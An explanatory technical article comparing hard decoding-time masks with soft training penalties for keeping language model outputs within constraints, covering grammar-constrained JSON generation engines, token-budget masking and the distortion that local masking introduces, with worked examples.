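# Hard Constraints at Decoding Time and Soft Penalties in Training as Ways to Keep a Language Model Within Bounds

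## What it means to forbid an output and what it means to penalise it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing what comes next. Companies and researchers use such models to write database queries, fill in structured forms for other software and answer questions from the public. Each of these jobs has unacceptable outputs, such as a query with a syntax error, a form with a missing bracket or a reply that helps someone hurt another person.

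Developers can keep a language model within bounds in two ways. They can run a second program alongside the model that removes every forbidden choice at each step, so that the forbidden output never appears. This enforces a hard constraint, a yes-or-no rule that every output must satisfy regardless of the effect on quality. Or they can change the model itself by training it with a soft penalty, a term in the training objective that worsens the model's score for forbidden behaviour. This makes the behaviour less frequent but still possible.

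### One token at a time

Language models work with tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step a model can produce any of tens of thousands of tokens (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021, *PICARD*).

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, set out the procedure. The model takes the text so far, prompt included, and computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities, all of them above zero and adding up to one. The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and starts again on the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end. If a is the model and y is a finished output, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

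a(y) = a(y₁) · a(y₂ | y₁) · a(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Decoding is the stage in which a program turns next-token probabilities into text. Random drawing is only one way to do it. A greedy decoder takes the most probable token every time. Hokamp and Liu (2017) explain in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* that this can lead to a poor output overall, because a good first step may have no good second step. Beam search, the usual compromise, keeps a handful of partial outputs at once, extends them all, and drops the weakest. These methods leave the model unchanged, whereas training adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) before anyone uses it.

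### Removing the forbidden tokens

A rule can be written as a function b(y) that returns 1 if a finished output y satisfies it and 0 if it does not. But b applies only to finished outputs, and the decoder has to choose each token before the rest is written. We therefore call a next token admissible if the output can still be completed in a way that satisfies the rule. For example, if the output must be a list in brackets, then after an opening bracket both a closing bracket and a list item are admissible. The end-of-text token is not, because it would leave the list unclosed.

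Masking sets the probability of every inadmissible token to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. With s for the text so far and v for a candidate token, the masked probabilities are:

q(v | s) = a(v | s) / α(s) if v is admissible after s, and q(v | s) = 0 otherwise

The divisor α(s) is the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gave to admissible tokens before masking. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and name. For example, suppose a model continues "The food was" with probability 0.6 for "bad", 0.3 for "cold" and 0.1 for "late". If the rule bans "bad", the feasible mass is 0.4, and the masked probabilities are 0.75 for "cold" and 0.25 for "late". The odds of "cold" to "late" are still three to one. The method is also called locally constrained decoding, "locally" because the rescaling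 takes only one step into account.

The checker is the part of the program that decides which tokens are admissible. How it does this depends on the rule, and for some rules it is hard. A checker is sound if it admits nothing invalid and complete if it rejects nothing valid. The guarantee depends on soundness, while completeness keeps legitimate outputs available. A filter that bans the word "kill" to stop threats is neither sound nor complete, because it misses threats that don't use the word and blocks advice on how to kill a frozen computer process.

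A checker can test for b perfectly even if b is the wrong rule. Kim and colleagues concede that when their filter does not accurately reflect the real requirement, an output can satisfy the filter and still be undesirable.

A smaller problem is that a sound mask ensures every finished output is valid but does not by itself ensure that the output will finish. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model under a mask can keep opening brackets indefinitely, because some continuation of some length would always close them all. Real systems stop after a fixed number of tokens, and an output cut off with brackets still open is invalid. Their remedy is a stricter mask, which admits a token only if a valid ending still fits into the tokens that remain.

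### Putting a price on violations

Soft penalties work on the model's parameters. Training normally minimises a task loss, a number that is high when the model does its job badly. A penalised objective adds a second term:

minimise L(θ) + λ · E[1 − b(y)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(θ) is the task loss, and λ is the penalty weight, which the developers choose. The term 1 − b(y) is 1 if the output y breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so its expectation E, taken over the training prompts and the model's possible responses to them, is the probability that an output breaks the rule.

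The penalty weight λ works as an exchange rate between violations and task loss. With λ at 10, one extra percentage point of violations adds 0.1 to the objective, so training favours the extra violations whenever they lower the task loss by more than 0.1. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties for this reason in *Position*. Developers who require a model to produce no unsafe responses may end up with one that produces a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, and nothing in the objective shows that they agreed to the trade. Lowering λ later relaxes the requirement further, but it can look like routine tuning.

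They also show that in some problems no weight gives the right answer. Their example, which is not about language, is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c · sin x for some fixed weight c. When c is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is twice the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum jumps to 0 degrees, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x is at its highest. When c is exactly 1, the two ends tie. No value of c gives 30 degrees, because the penalised curve bulges upwards and so its lowest points are always at the ends.

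It is hard to say how often neural networks behave like this toy example because, as Ramirez and colleagues note, checking would mean solving the constrained version first. They also make the more practical complaint that fixed penalty weights are slow to tune. Finding a weight that removed half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do the job in one. The constrained method they use as an illustration replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training raises while a limit is exceeded and lowers while it is met. Training then aims at a stated level instead of an unstated trade-off. They grant, though, that a model that meets a limit on the training data may not meet it on new data, and that penalties work well enough for expressing a preference.

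A mask sets the probability of inadmissible tokens to zero in every output, including responses to unforeseen prompts. A training penalty is computed as an average over the training data, and it makes violations less likely but can't rule them out, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability however long training goes on.

### How small risks add up

The difference between "very unlikely" and "zero" is small for a single token but grows with the length of the output. Suppose that, after successful training, each token has a probability of 0.0001 of breaking the rule, independently of the others. The probability that a 1,000-token output contains no violation is then 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905, so roughly 9.5% of outputs break the rule. At 10,000 tokens, about 63% do.

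Better training reduces violations, but the risk at each token still adds up over a long output. Cutting the per-token risk tenfold, to one in 100,000, still leaves about 1% of the 1,000-token outputs in violation. Reducing that to one output in 10,000 requires a per-token risk of about one in ten million. With a sound mask, the risk is zero at every step, so it remains zero however long the output is.

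The calculation assumes that violations are independent, but in practice they probably cluster. A chat model that starts to answer a dangerous question is likely to go on answering it for many tokens. For the same average risk per token, clustering means fewer bad outputs, but each is worse. The calculation is therefore not a forecast for any real model. Even under different assumptions, a rate that seems negligible per token may not be negligible per document, and a service that produces millions of documents will encounter whatever violations remain.

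### The least distorted model that never breaks the rule

Forbidding outputs has a price of its own, and measuring it takes a standard of comparison. A model that answers every prompt with the same harmless sentence never breaks the rule and is useless. What one would like is the original model with the forbidden outputs taken out and nothing else changed. That is the constrained target:

g(y) = a(y) · b(y) / Z

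The constant Z is the sum of a(y) over all outputs that satisfy the rule, and it makes g add up to one. It is also the acceptance rate, the share of the original model's samples that satisfy the rule.

Among the permitted outputs, g keeps the original odds, so it preserves what the model has learned about their relative likelihood. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model gives the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences satisfy the rule, the ratio under g is still exactly 100.

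The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For distributions p and r it is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of p(y)/r(y):

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / r(y) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and r generally changes its value. Every output that the constrained target g can produce has g(y)/a(y) = 1/Z, so KL(g ‖ a) = −log Z. This divergence is 0.1 nats if the model already satisfies the rule 90.5% of the time, as in the example above, and 4.6 nats if it does so 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues also prove that for any other distribution p that never breaks the rule, KL(p ‖ a) equals −log Z plus KL(p ‖ g). Since the extra term cannot be negative, no distribution that always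 obeys the rule is closer to the original model than g.

Rejection sampling draws exact samples from g by generating whole outputs and discarding those that break the rule until one passes. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the acceptance rate, so about 1.1 attempts at a rate of 90.5% and 100 at a rate of 1%. Dang and colleagues call the method impractical for complex constraints, where acceptance rates can be vanishingly small.

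Masking needs only one attempt, but it does not in general sample from the constrained target g. Multiplying the masking formula over all the steps gives a valid output y the probability a(y) divided by the product of the feasible masses along the way, whereas the constrained target divides a(y) by the same Z for every output. Distortion is the difference between the masked model's distribution and the constrained target, and it arises because the product varies from one output to the next. If each of the 1,000 steps in the earlier example has a feasible mass of 0.9999, the product is the same for every output of that length, and there is no distortion.

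Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". Many sentences about mosquitoes raising the risk of something end in that word, so the constrained target makes such sentences less likely from their opening words. A mask has no effect until "malaria" would come next, and then it forces another word in its place.

The feasible mass α measures how much the mask changes the model's probabilities. Reddy and colleagues show that, at any one step, the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the model's own is log(1/α). This is 0.7 nats when the feasible mass is one half and 4.6 nats when it is 0.01. The sum of these divergences over an output, averaged over the masked model's outputs, is the masked model's KL divergence from the original, which is never less than −log Z.

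### Hard or soft, decoding or training

Whether a constraint is hard or soft is a separate choice from whether it applies during decoding or training. Most practice pairs hard constraints with decoding and soft ones with training, but all four combinations exist.

| | At decoding time | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | A mask that removes every token that would break SQL grammar | An architecture that cannot produce the violation, such as an output layer with no entry for a banned token |
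| Soft penalty or pressure | A prompt that asks for the required format | A KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the model it started from |

A prompt is a soft constraint that acts at decoding time, changing the model's output probabilities but not its parameters. Reddy and colleagues observe that instructions and worked examples improve a model's adherence to a format but do not rule out invalid outputs. A prompt is not strictly a penalty, because it is not part of a training objective, but like a penalty it can discourage an output without forbidding it.

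The hard training cell has the fewest methods. Ramirez and colleagues mention projection (moving the parameters back into the permitted region after each update) and specialised architectures as ways to enforce a requirement by construction, but add that modern deep learning often lacks the structure these methods need. Papers about training also use "hard" in a weaker sense. In *Position*, a paper about making a model's answers to related questions agree, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write both a "hard constraint" and a "soft constraint" as training objectives. The soft version adds a weighted consistency term to the objective, while the hard version restricts the search to parameters that satisfy the consistency condition. In both, the consistency term is an expectation over sampled responses. A limit on an average, however strictly training enforces it, guarantees little about any single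 output unless the limit is zero.

### Where the methods came from

Decoding-time constraints entered neural text generation through machine translation, and the early ones required words instead of forbidding them. Hokamp and Liu wanted a translator's corrections to appear in the next draft without retraining the model. Their grid beam search groups partial outputs by how many of the required tokens they contain. At each step, it can extend a partial output freely, start a required phrase or continue one it has begun, and only outputs that contain every required phrase can be chosen as the final translation. In a simulated English-to-German editing session, three rounds of corrections of up to three words each raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 18.4 to 43.9. Some of that rise is automatic, since the corrections came from the reference.

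Two rival algorithms, grid beam search and constrained beam search, appeared within about a year of each other. According to the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the computation required grows linearly with the number of constraints for grid beam search and exponentially for constrained beam search, while a 2018 method by Post and Vilar keeps it constant. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, found that grid beam search tends to place the easy phrases first and leave the hard ones to the end of the sentence. Their corrected version removes this bias and finds more probable sentences.

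Constraints on grammar came next. In 2021 Scholak and colleagues published PICARD, which attaches a parser to a model that writes SQL, the standard language for database queries, and rejects inadmissible tokens at every step. It raised fine-tuned models from middling performance to the best results then known on two benchmarks. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) reports that PICARD also catches some references to tables that do not exist, and that it saves time by checking only the few most probable tokens at each step. *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023) credits it with eliminating invalid queries "almost entirely"; a constraint that is hard in principle can still let some invalid outputs through if its implementation is imperfect. Reddy and colleagues trace a line from these systems to current engines such as Outlines and XGrammar, and to the commercial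 interfaces through which developers call language models.

Penalty methods are older than neural networks. *Constrained domain adaptation for Image segmentation* (2019) gives the textbook account, in which the constrained problem is replaced with an unconstrained one that includes a term that grows when the constraints are violated. The paper notes that this does not guarantee that the constraints will hold, but uses the method because it fits so easily into ordinary training. Ramirez and colleagues exempt the classical methods from their criticism because those methods penalise only violations of a limit, whereas much of deep learning penalises the limited quantity itself, with a fixed weight.

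The most important penalty for language models came from control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted to improve networks that generated melodies and molecules by rewarding them for following music theory or for chemical validity. Training on reward alone would have overwritten what the networks had learned from data, so the researchers subtracted from the reward the KL divergence between the network being trained and a frozen copy of the original. They credit this idea to earlier work by Todorov and by Kappen and colleagues. Listeners preferred the new melodies, and a higher percentage of the molecules were valid.

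*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same idea to language models, with a reward learned from human judgements. The frozen original is now generally called the reference model, and the penalty weight is called β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still uses these terms, with β setting how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

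## JSON output: ruling out invalid tokens one step at a time

JSON is a text format in which programs exchange data. A typical JSON object, such as `{"city": "Oslo", "guests": 4}`, is a set of named fields inside braces. A program will usually reject an object if a brace is missing or if the number of guests arrives as the word "four". Developers describe the fields and types they need in a schema, and the standard language for schemas is JSON Schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, call masking the dominant way of making language models keep to such formats. The rules are exact and a program can check them without judging meaning, so JSON is close to an ideal case for a hard constraint.

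### From the schema to a finished output

The schema `{"x": integer}`, for example, describes an object with a single field, x, whose value must be an integer. Before generation starts, the engine (the program that computes the masks) converts the schema into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. Eight states are enough if we leave out spaces, minus signs and numbers that start with a zero.

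From state 0, the start, the characters `{`, `"`, `x`, `"` and `:` lead in order through states 1 to 5, and no other character is allowed at any of these steps. In state 5, any digit from 1 to 9 leads to state 6, where further digits leave the state unchanged. A closing brace leads from state 6 to state 7, the accepting state, in which the object is complete.

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead otherwise. A token is admissible if its characters take the automaton from the current state to a live one. From state 5, the token `12` is admissible because it leads to state 6, which is live, but `12,` is not admissible because it fails at the comma.

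Suppose the prompt describes a room with twelve chairs and asks for the number of chairs as x. With invented probabilities, generation could go like this:

| Text so far | State | Model's probabilities | Feasible mass | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | `Sure` 0.50, `{"` 0.40, `{` 0.10 | 0.50 | `{"` 0.80, `{` 0.20 |
| `{"` | 2 | `x` 0.60, `chairs` 0.40 | 0.60 | `x` 1.00 |
| `{"x` | 3 | `":` 0.95, `"` 0.04, `_` 0.01 | 0.99 | `":` 0.96, `"` 0.04 |
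| `{"x":` | 5 | `12` 0.60, `"` 0.25, `1` 0.15 | 0.75 | `12` 0.80, `1` 0.20 |
| `{"x":12` | 6 | `}` 0.90, `,` 0.08, `0` 0.02 | 0.92 | `}` 0.98, `0` 0.02 |
| `{"x":12}` | 7 | end of text 0.70, line break 0.30 | 0.70 | end of text 1.00 |

The model would produce this exact sequence about 9% of the time without the mask and about 60% of the time with it. In the fourth row, the mask removes a quotation mark that would have opened the word "twelve". The mask would also have allowed 13, so it does not ensure that the number is right.

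The automaton doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so the engine can work out which tokens are allowed in each state before generation begins. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper behind the Outlines engine, describes an index that lists these tokens by state. To build it, the engine runs every token in the vocabulary through the automaton from every state and stores the ones the automaton can read in full. During generation, it only has to look up the list for the current state.

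### Nested structures need a stack

A finite automaton can track nested structures only up to a fixed depth, because it has a fixed number of states and closing a structure correctly requires a record of every open brace and bracket, in order. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives an example of a schema that exceeds this limit, in which each element of a web page may contain further elements of the same kind, to any depth.

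Engines that support unlimited nesting use a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to each other and to themselves. One rule might define a value as an integer or a list, and another might define a list as an opening bracket, some values separated by commas, and a closing bracket. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, which has a small automaton for each rule plus a stack. When one rule calls another, the engine puts the place to resume on top of the stack, and it removes that entry when the inner rule is complete. After `[[5`, the stack records two open lists, so the tokens `]` and `]]` are allowed but `]]]` is not.

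Tokens such as `]]` make the job harder because they don't always match the grammar's symbols, such as a bracket or a quotation mark. Tokenizers merge frequent character sequences, so a single token can cover the end of one symbol and the start of the next. An engine that compared each token with one symbol at a time would reject `{"` and force the model to write `{` and then `"`. The text is the same, but that split may have been rare in the model's training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* calls such tokens bridge tokens and finds that engines that ignore them push the model into tokens it would otherwise hardly ever produce.

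In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) describe a related weakness in Outlines. Its method for grammars considers only the most recent symbol and can misjudge a token that spans several symbols. The XGrammar engine follows the text byte by byte because some tokens end partway through a character.

### Computing the masks fast enough

The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens. In a test by Dong and colleagues, an unoptimised pushdown automaton took 66 milliseconds per step to check all of them against the JSON grammar. The smallest Llama 3.1 model takes about 6 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor to compute the token probabilities, so checking every token this way would make generation more than ten times slower.

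A stack can take infinitely many forms, so no table can list the mask for each. But for nearly every token, XGrammar needs only the top of the stack to determine whether the token is valid. Inside a list, after `[5`, the token `,7` is valid however many other lists are open. The token `]]` is valid only if there is a second list to close after the current one. Dong and colleagues found that only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens, under 1%, depended on the rest of the stack. XGrammar checks all the others in advance. It also works out which characters can follow each rule, which cuts the remainder to 120 tokens, and the time per mask falls from 66 milliseconds to 0.018.

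The llguidance engine does less work in advance. It stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens that start with the same characters share a branch, so a syntax error in those characters rules out the whole branch. A fast first stage groups characters into units such as numbers and strings. Guidance, the project that develops the engine, reports that the slower grammar parser is involved in only 0.1% to 1% of token checks.

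Software agents (models that act by calling other programs, or tools) have made preparation time more important, because each request can come with a different set of tools and therefore a different grammar. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests that each drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same grammar, but 96% of the component structures had appeared in an earlier request. XGrammar-2 stores masks for components instead of whole grammars and computes most masks only when generation first reaches the component.

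The published figures vary widely, partly because the tasks and machines differ:

| Engine | Preparing a new grammar | Added time per token | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 3.5 to 8 seconds | 15 to 31 ms | Geng and colleagues, JSON schemas |
| XGrammar | more than 1 second | under 0.04 ms | Li and colleagues (preparation, tool calls); Dong and colleagues (per token, JSON) |
| llguidance | 0.002 seconds | 0.05 ms | Guidance, JSON schemas |
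| llguidance | not stated | 0.25 to more than 1 ms | Li and colleagues, tool calls |
| XGrammar-2 | about 0.01 seconds | about 0.013 ms | Li and colleagues, tool calls |

The figures for Outlines are differences between generation with the engine and without it, while the per-token figures for the other engines are the time to compute a mask. The two sets of llguidance figures disagree by a factor of 5 to 20, and its documentation for a later release still gives about 0.05 milliseconds. Both sources have their own engine to promote, so an independent comparison would be more useful than either.

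For most users the difference hardly matters, because the CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the model. In complete systems, Li and colleagues measured a gap of at most 6% between generation with XGrammar-2 and without constraints.

A mask can even save time. After `{"` in the example above, the schema allows only `x":`, so an engine can append those characters without running the model. Geng and colleagues measured 6 to 9 milliseconds per token with Guidance, a framework that skips ahead this way, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints.

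The way a developer writes the grammar also affects speed. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always give the same masks but can require very different amounts of computation. One of their grammars defines a text as a letter followed by a shorter text, and an engine following it does a constant amount of work per letter. The other defines a text as two shorter texts joined together, so the engine has to track every way of splitting what it has read, and the work per letter grows with the square of the length.

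### Training alone and training with a mask

OpenAI published a direct comparison in August 2024, when it added schema enforcement to its API. It had trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas and produce matching output. On the company's own test of complex schemas, the trained model complied 93% of the time, while GPT-4 from June 2023 scored below 40%. OpenAI judged that 93% was still too unreliable for developers to build on, so it added a mask computed from a context-free grammar, which raised the score to 100%.

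Failures add up over repeated calls as they do over tokens. If each call independently has a 93% chance of being valid, ten calls in a row are all valid only 48% of the time. The comparison is two years old and covers one model on a test its maker designed, so it is weak evidence of how often current models break a schema without a mask. It does show the two methods working together, with training preventing most of the failures and the mask preventing the rest.

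Later tests on open models show the same pattern with larger gaps. Li and colleagues ran four Llama models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right tool with the right arguments. Without a mask, between 22% and 67% of the outputs satisfied the schema, and the rate for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was only 52%. With XGrammar-2, every tool call the models produced was valid.

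### What a perfect score covers

Alpay and Senturk give a short proof of the guarantee behind these results. The mask allows a token only if the resulting text can still be completed to satisfy the grammar. It allows the end-of-text token only when the text already satisfies the grammar, so any output that ends with that token is valid. The proof assumes that the checker is sound and that generation ends, and it guarantees only the output's form.

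Soundness is harder to achieve for JSON Schema than for the toy schema above, because the full language has dozens of features, including conditional rules, text patterns and limits on the length of a list. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six engines on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the model's output then complied. Four of the collections show the range:

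| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 79% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 52% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 9% |

The first three columns come from a small Llama model with one billion parameters and the last from OpenAI's own model, so the last column is not directly comparable with the others. OpenAI's figures are low mostly because its interface rejected many schemas. It accepted only 9% of the largest GitHub schemas, but the output complied with every schema it accepted. Google's Gemini was stricter still, accepting 86% of the function-call schemas, 8% of the smallest GitHub ones in the table and fewer than 1% in six other collections. Geng and colleagues conclude that the commercial providers chose to support only the features they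 could enforce reliably.

The open engines accept more schemas but enforce fewer of their rules. Geng and colleagues also ran them on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features with examples of valid and invalid data. XGrammar failed to process at least one schema in only 3 categories but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance let invalid data through in only 1 category but failed to process at least one schema in 25. A developer may prefer an engine that rejects a schema outright to one that silently drops a rule, because the developer may not realize that the output is no longer guaranteed to follow the schema.

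These results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. Guidance performed best overall in a benchmark that its own project publishes, though others can easily check how often open engines accept schemas and how often their output violates them.

An implementation can also make the opposite error and remove valid tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* found published implementations that did this or that never finished preparing simple grammars. The paper calls these soundness bugs, although in logic a checker that rejects valid tokens is usually called incomplete. Removing valid tokens never produces an invalid output, so a test that counts only invalid outputs will miss the error.

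Even a sound checker does not verify content, so it cannot catch a well-formed call with the wrong argument. In the tool-calling test by Li and colleagues, all the masked calls were valid in form, but the share that were correct ranged from 33% for the smallest model to 86% for the largest. The mask still helped considerably, because a malformed call always counts as a failure. The model with three billion parameters was right 78% of the time with a mask, while the one with 70 billion was right 46% of the time without one.

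OpenAI's announcement includes the same warning, with the example of a mathematical solution that fits the schema but contains a mistaken step. Newer benchmarks have begun to measure the accuracy of the values separately from compliance with the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores both, because earlier work found that masking distorts a model's distribution and that required formats can weaken its reasoning.

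A required format can also override a refusal that a model has learned in training. OpenAI deliberately exempts refusals from its guarantee that output will match the schema, and its interface returns them in a separate field.

### Finishing within a token budget

The guarantee also depends on generation finishing. OpenAI lists truncation among the ways its output can fail to match a schema, and its responses include a field that shows whether generation stopped early.

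A local mask cannot stop a model from adding valid tokens without ever completing the JSON. Wherever a schema allows objects inside objects, the model can keep opening new ones, as in `{"a":{"a":{"a":`, just as it could with the opening brackets described earlier. Even the toy schema allows endless output, because state 6 always accepts another digit. Dang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, Outlines, XGrammar and the system behind OpenAI's interface all use local masks and so do not guarantee a valid output within a given number of tokens.

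Their stricter mask, which they call globally constrained decoding, combines two records for a budget of n tokens:

- The forward record αₜ(s, v) is 1 if token v, placed at step t after the text so far, would lead to state s.
- The backward record βₜ(s) is 1 if some sequence of n − t further tokens leads from state s to an accepting state. Padding tokens fill up the sequence if the object is complete before the budget runs out.

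The mask admits v at step t only if both records are 1 for at least one state s. The engine computes the backward record once for each schema and budget, working back from the end. With no tokens left, it marks only accepting states as 1. With one token left, it also marks every state from which a single token leads to an accepting state, and it continues this way back to the start. The engine updates the forward record after each token the model writes.

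With the tokens in the table above, completing `{"x": integer}` takes at least five more tokens from state 1, four from state 2, three from state 3, two from state 5 and one, the closing brace, from state 6. If the budget is five tokens, not counting the end-of-text token, a local mask still admits both `{` and `{"` at the start. The global mask rejects `{` because it leads to state 1, which needs five more tokens when only four remain. It admits `{"` because state 2 needs only four. After `{"x":12`, one token remains. Another digit would leave the object open, so the global mask admits only the closing brace.

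Dang and colleagues compared the two masks on 1,000 function-calling tasks, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a 128-token budget. Both masks ran inside a sampler that develops several candidate outputs in parallel. The local mask satisfied the JSON constraint 95.3% of the time with four candidates and 95.4% with sixteen. For calls in a Python-like format, the figures were 98.1% and 99.2%. The global mask reached 100% in every case.

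Masking adds little time, because the engine represents both records as matrices and processes the whole vocabulary at once on the graphics processor. Generation took 1.08 times as long with the local mask as with no mask, and 1.10 times as long with the global mask.

The method works on finite automata, which cannot represent unlimited nesting. They can still represent all the nesting that fits into a fixed number of tokens, but the automaton can become very large. Dang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that takes fields x1 to xn and y1 to yn and requires at least one complete pair, such as x3 and y3. A deterministic automaton, which is in exactly one state at a time, needs separate states for different combinations of fields already present, so its size grows exponentially with n. A nondeterministic automaton can be in several states at once and track each pair in a separate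 branch, so its size grows only linearly. For the SQL grammar in their experiments, the token-level nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, while building a deterministic one ran out of memory.

A guaranteed ending may also come in the wrong place. If the correct value is a long number and the budget runs out halfway through it, the global mask closes the object after the digits that fit. The result is valid JSON with the wrong number. A local mask would have left the object open, so the receiving program would at least have reported an error.

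## Short strings and molecules: how masking changes the odds among valid outputs

A mask on JSON guarantees a valid output, but it can change which valid output the model writes. A schema usually allows too many outputs to list, so the change is easier to see in strings of a few bits, where all the probabilities fit in a small table.

### Three bits and five bits

Dang and colleagues consider a model that writes three bits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so all eight strings have probability 1/8. The constraint requires exactly one 1, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. These were equally likely before, so each has probability 1/3 in the constrained target distribution.

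A masked model produces 100 half of the time. The mask allows both bits at the first step, because a string can still end validly after either one. It therefore leaves the first bit's probabilities unchanged, and half of all outputs start with 1. After a 1, the mask allows only zeros, so all of those outputs become 100. The outputs that start with 0 split evenly between 001 and 010.

| String | Model | Feasible mass at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Product | Masked model | Constrained target |
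|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The mask tests whether a first bit has any valid continuation, but not how many it has.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, adapt a more extreme example from Park and colleagues. A five-bit string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, while one that starts with 1 can continue in any way. This leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, and each has probability 1/17, or about 6%, under the constrained target. A masked model starts with 0 half of the time and must then continue with zeros, so it writes 00000 with probability 1/2.

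The error grows without limit as strings get longer. With twenty bits and the same rule, there are 524,289 valid strings, and a masked model still writes the all-zero string half of the time, about 262,000 times as often as it should.

### What masking divides by

A masked model gives a valid output y the probability q(y) = a(y) / A(y), where A(y) is the product of the feasible masses along its path. The odds between two valid outputs y and y′ are then

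q(y) / q(y′) = [a(y) / a(y′)] · [A(y′) / A(y)]

The first factor is the model's own odds, which the constrained target preserves. The second is the distortion, which disappears only if both outputs have the same product. Since the constrained target divides every a(y) by the acceptance rate Z, a masked model overproduces a valid output exactly when A(y) is smaller than Z. In the three-bit example, Z is 3/8. The model overproduces 100, whose product is 1/4, and underproduces the other two strings, whose products are both 1/2.

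A small feasible mass means the model gave most of its probability to a violation at that point. Masking therefore inflates the probability of valid outputs that share their opening tokens with a high-probability invalid one. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this in ordinary code completion. A programmer needs the rank of a matrix from PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and the code so far ends in `torch.`. The model gives 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer has, and 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gives only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists but computes something else.

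Under a mask, the model writes `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time. The token `matrix` is allowed because some valid names start with it, and the model generates it with probability 60.46%. After the underscore, 99.59% of the probability is on `rank`, which the mask removes, and most of the rest is on `power`. The original odds were 96 to 1 in favour of `linalg.matrix_rank` over `matrix_power`, but the mask changes them to nearly 3 to 1 in favour of `matrix_power`.

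### The exact correction

The missing information is how likely the model is to finish validly after each candidate token. Let h(s) be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the text s, ends with a valid output. Bayes' rule then gives the next-token probabilities of the constrained target:

g(v | s) = a(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

Here sv is the text s with the token v added. Multiplying this formula over all the steps of a valid output y cancels every h except the first and the last. The last is 1, because the finished output is valid, and the first is Z, the model's chance of producing a valid output before it has written anything. The product is therefore a(y)/Z, the constrained target. This kind of reweighting is called a Doob h-transform.

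In the three-bit example, two of the four continuations after 0 are valid, but only one of the four after 1, so h is 1/2 after 0 and 1/4 after 1. The corrected model therefore starts with 0 two-thirds of the time, and each of the three valid strings has probability 1/3. In the five-bit example, h is 1/16 after 0 and 1 after 1, so the corrected model starts with 0 with probability 1/17.

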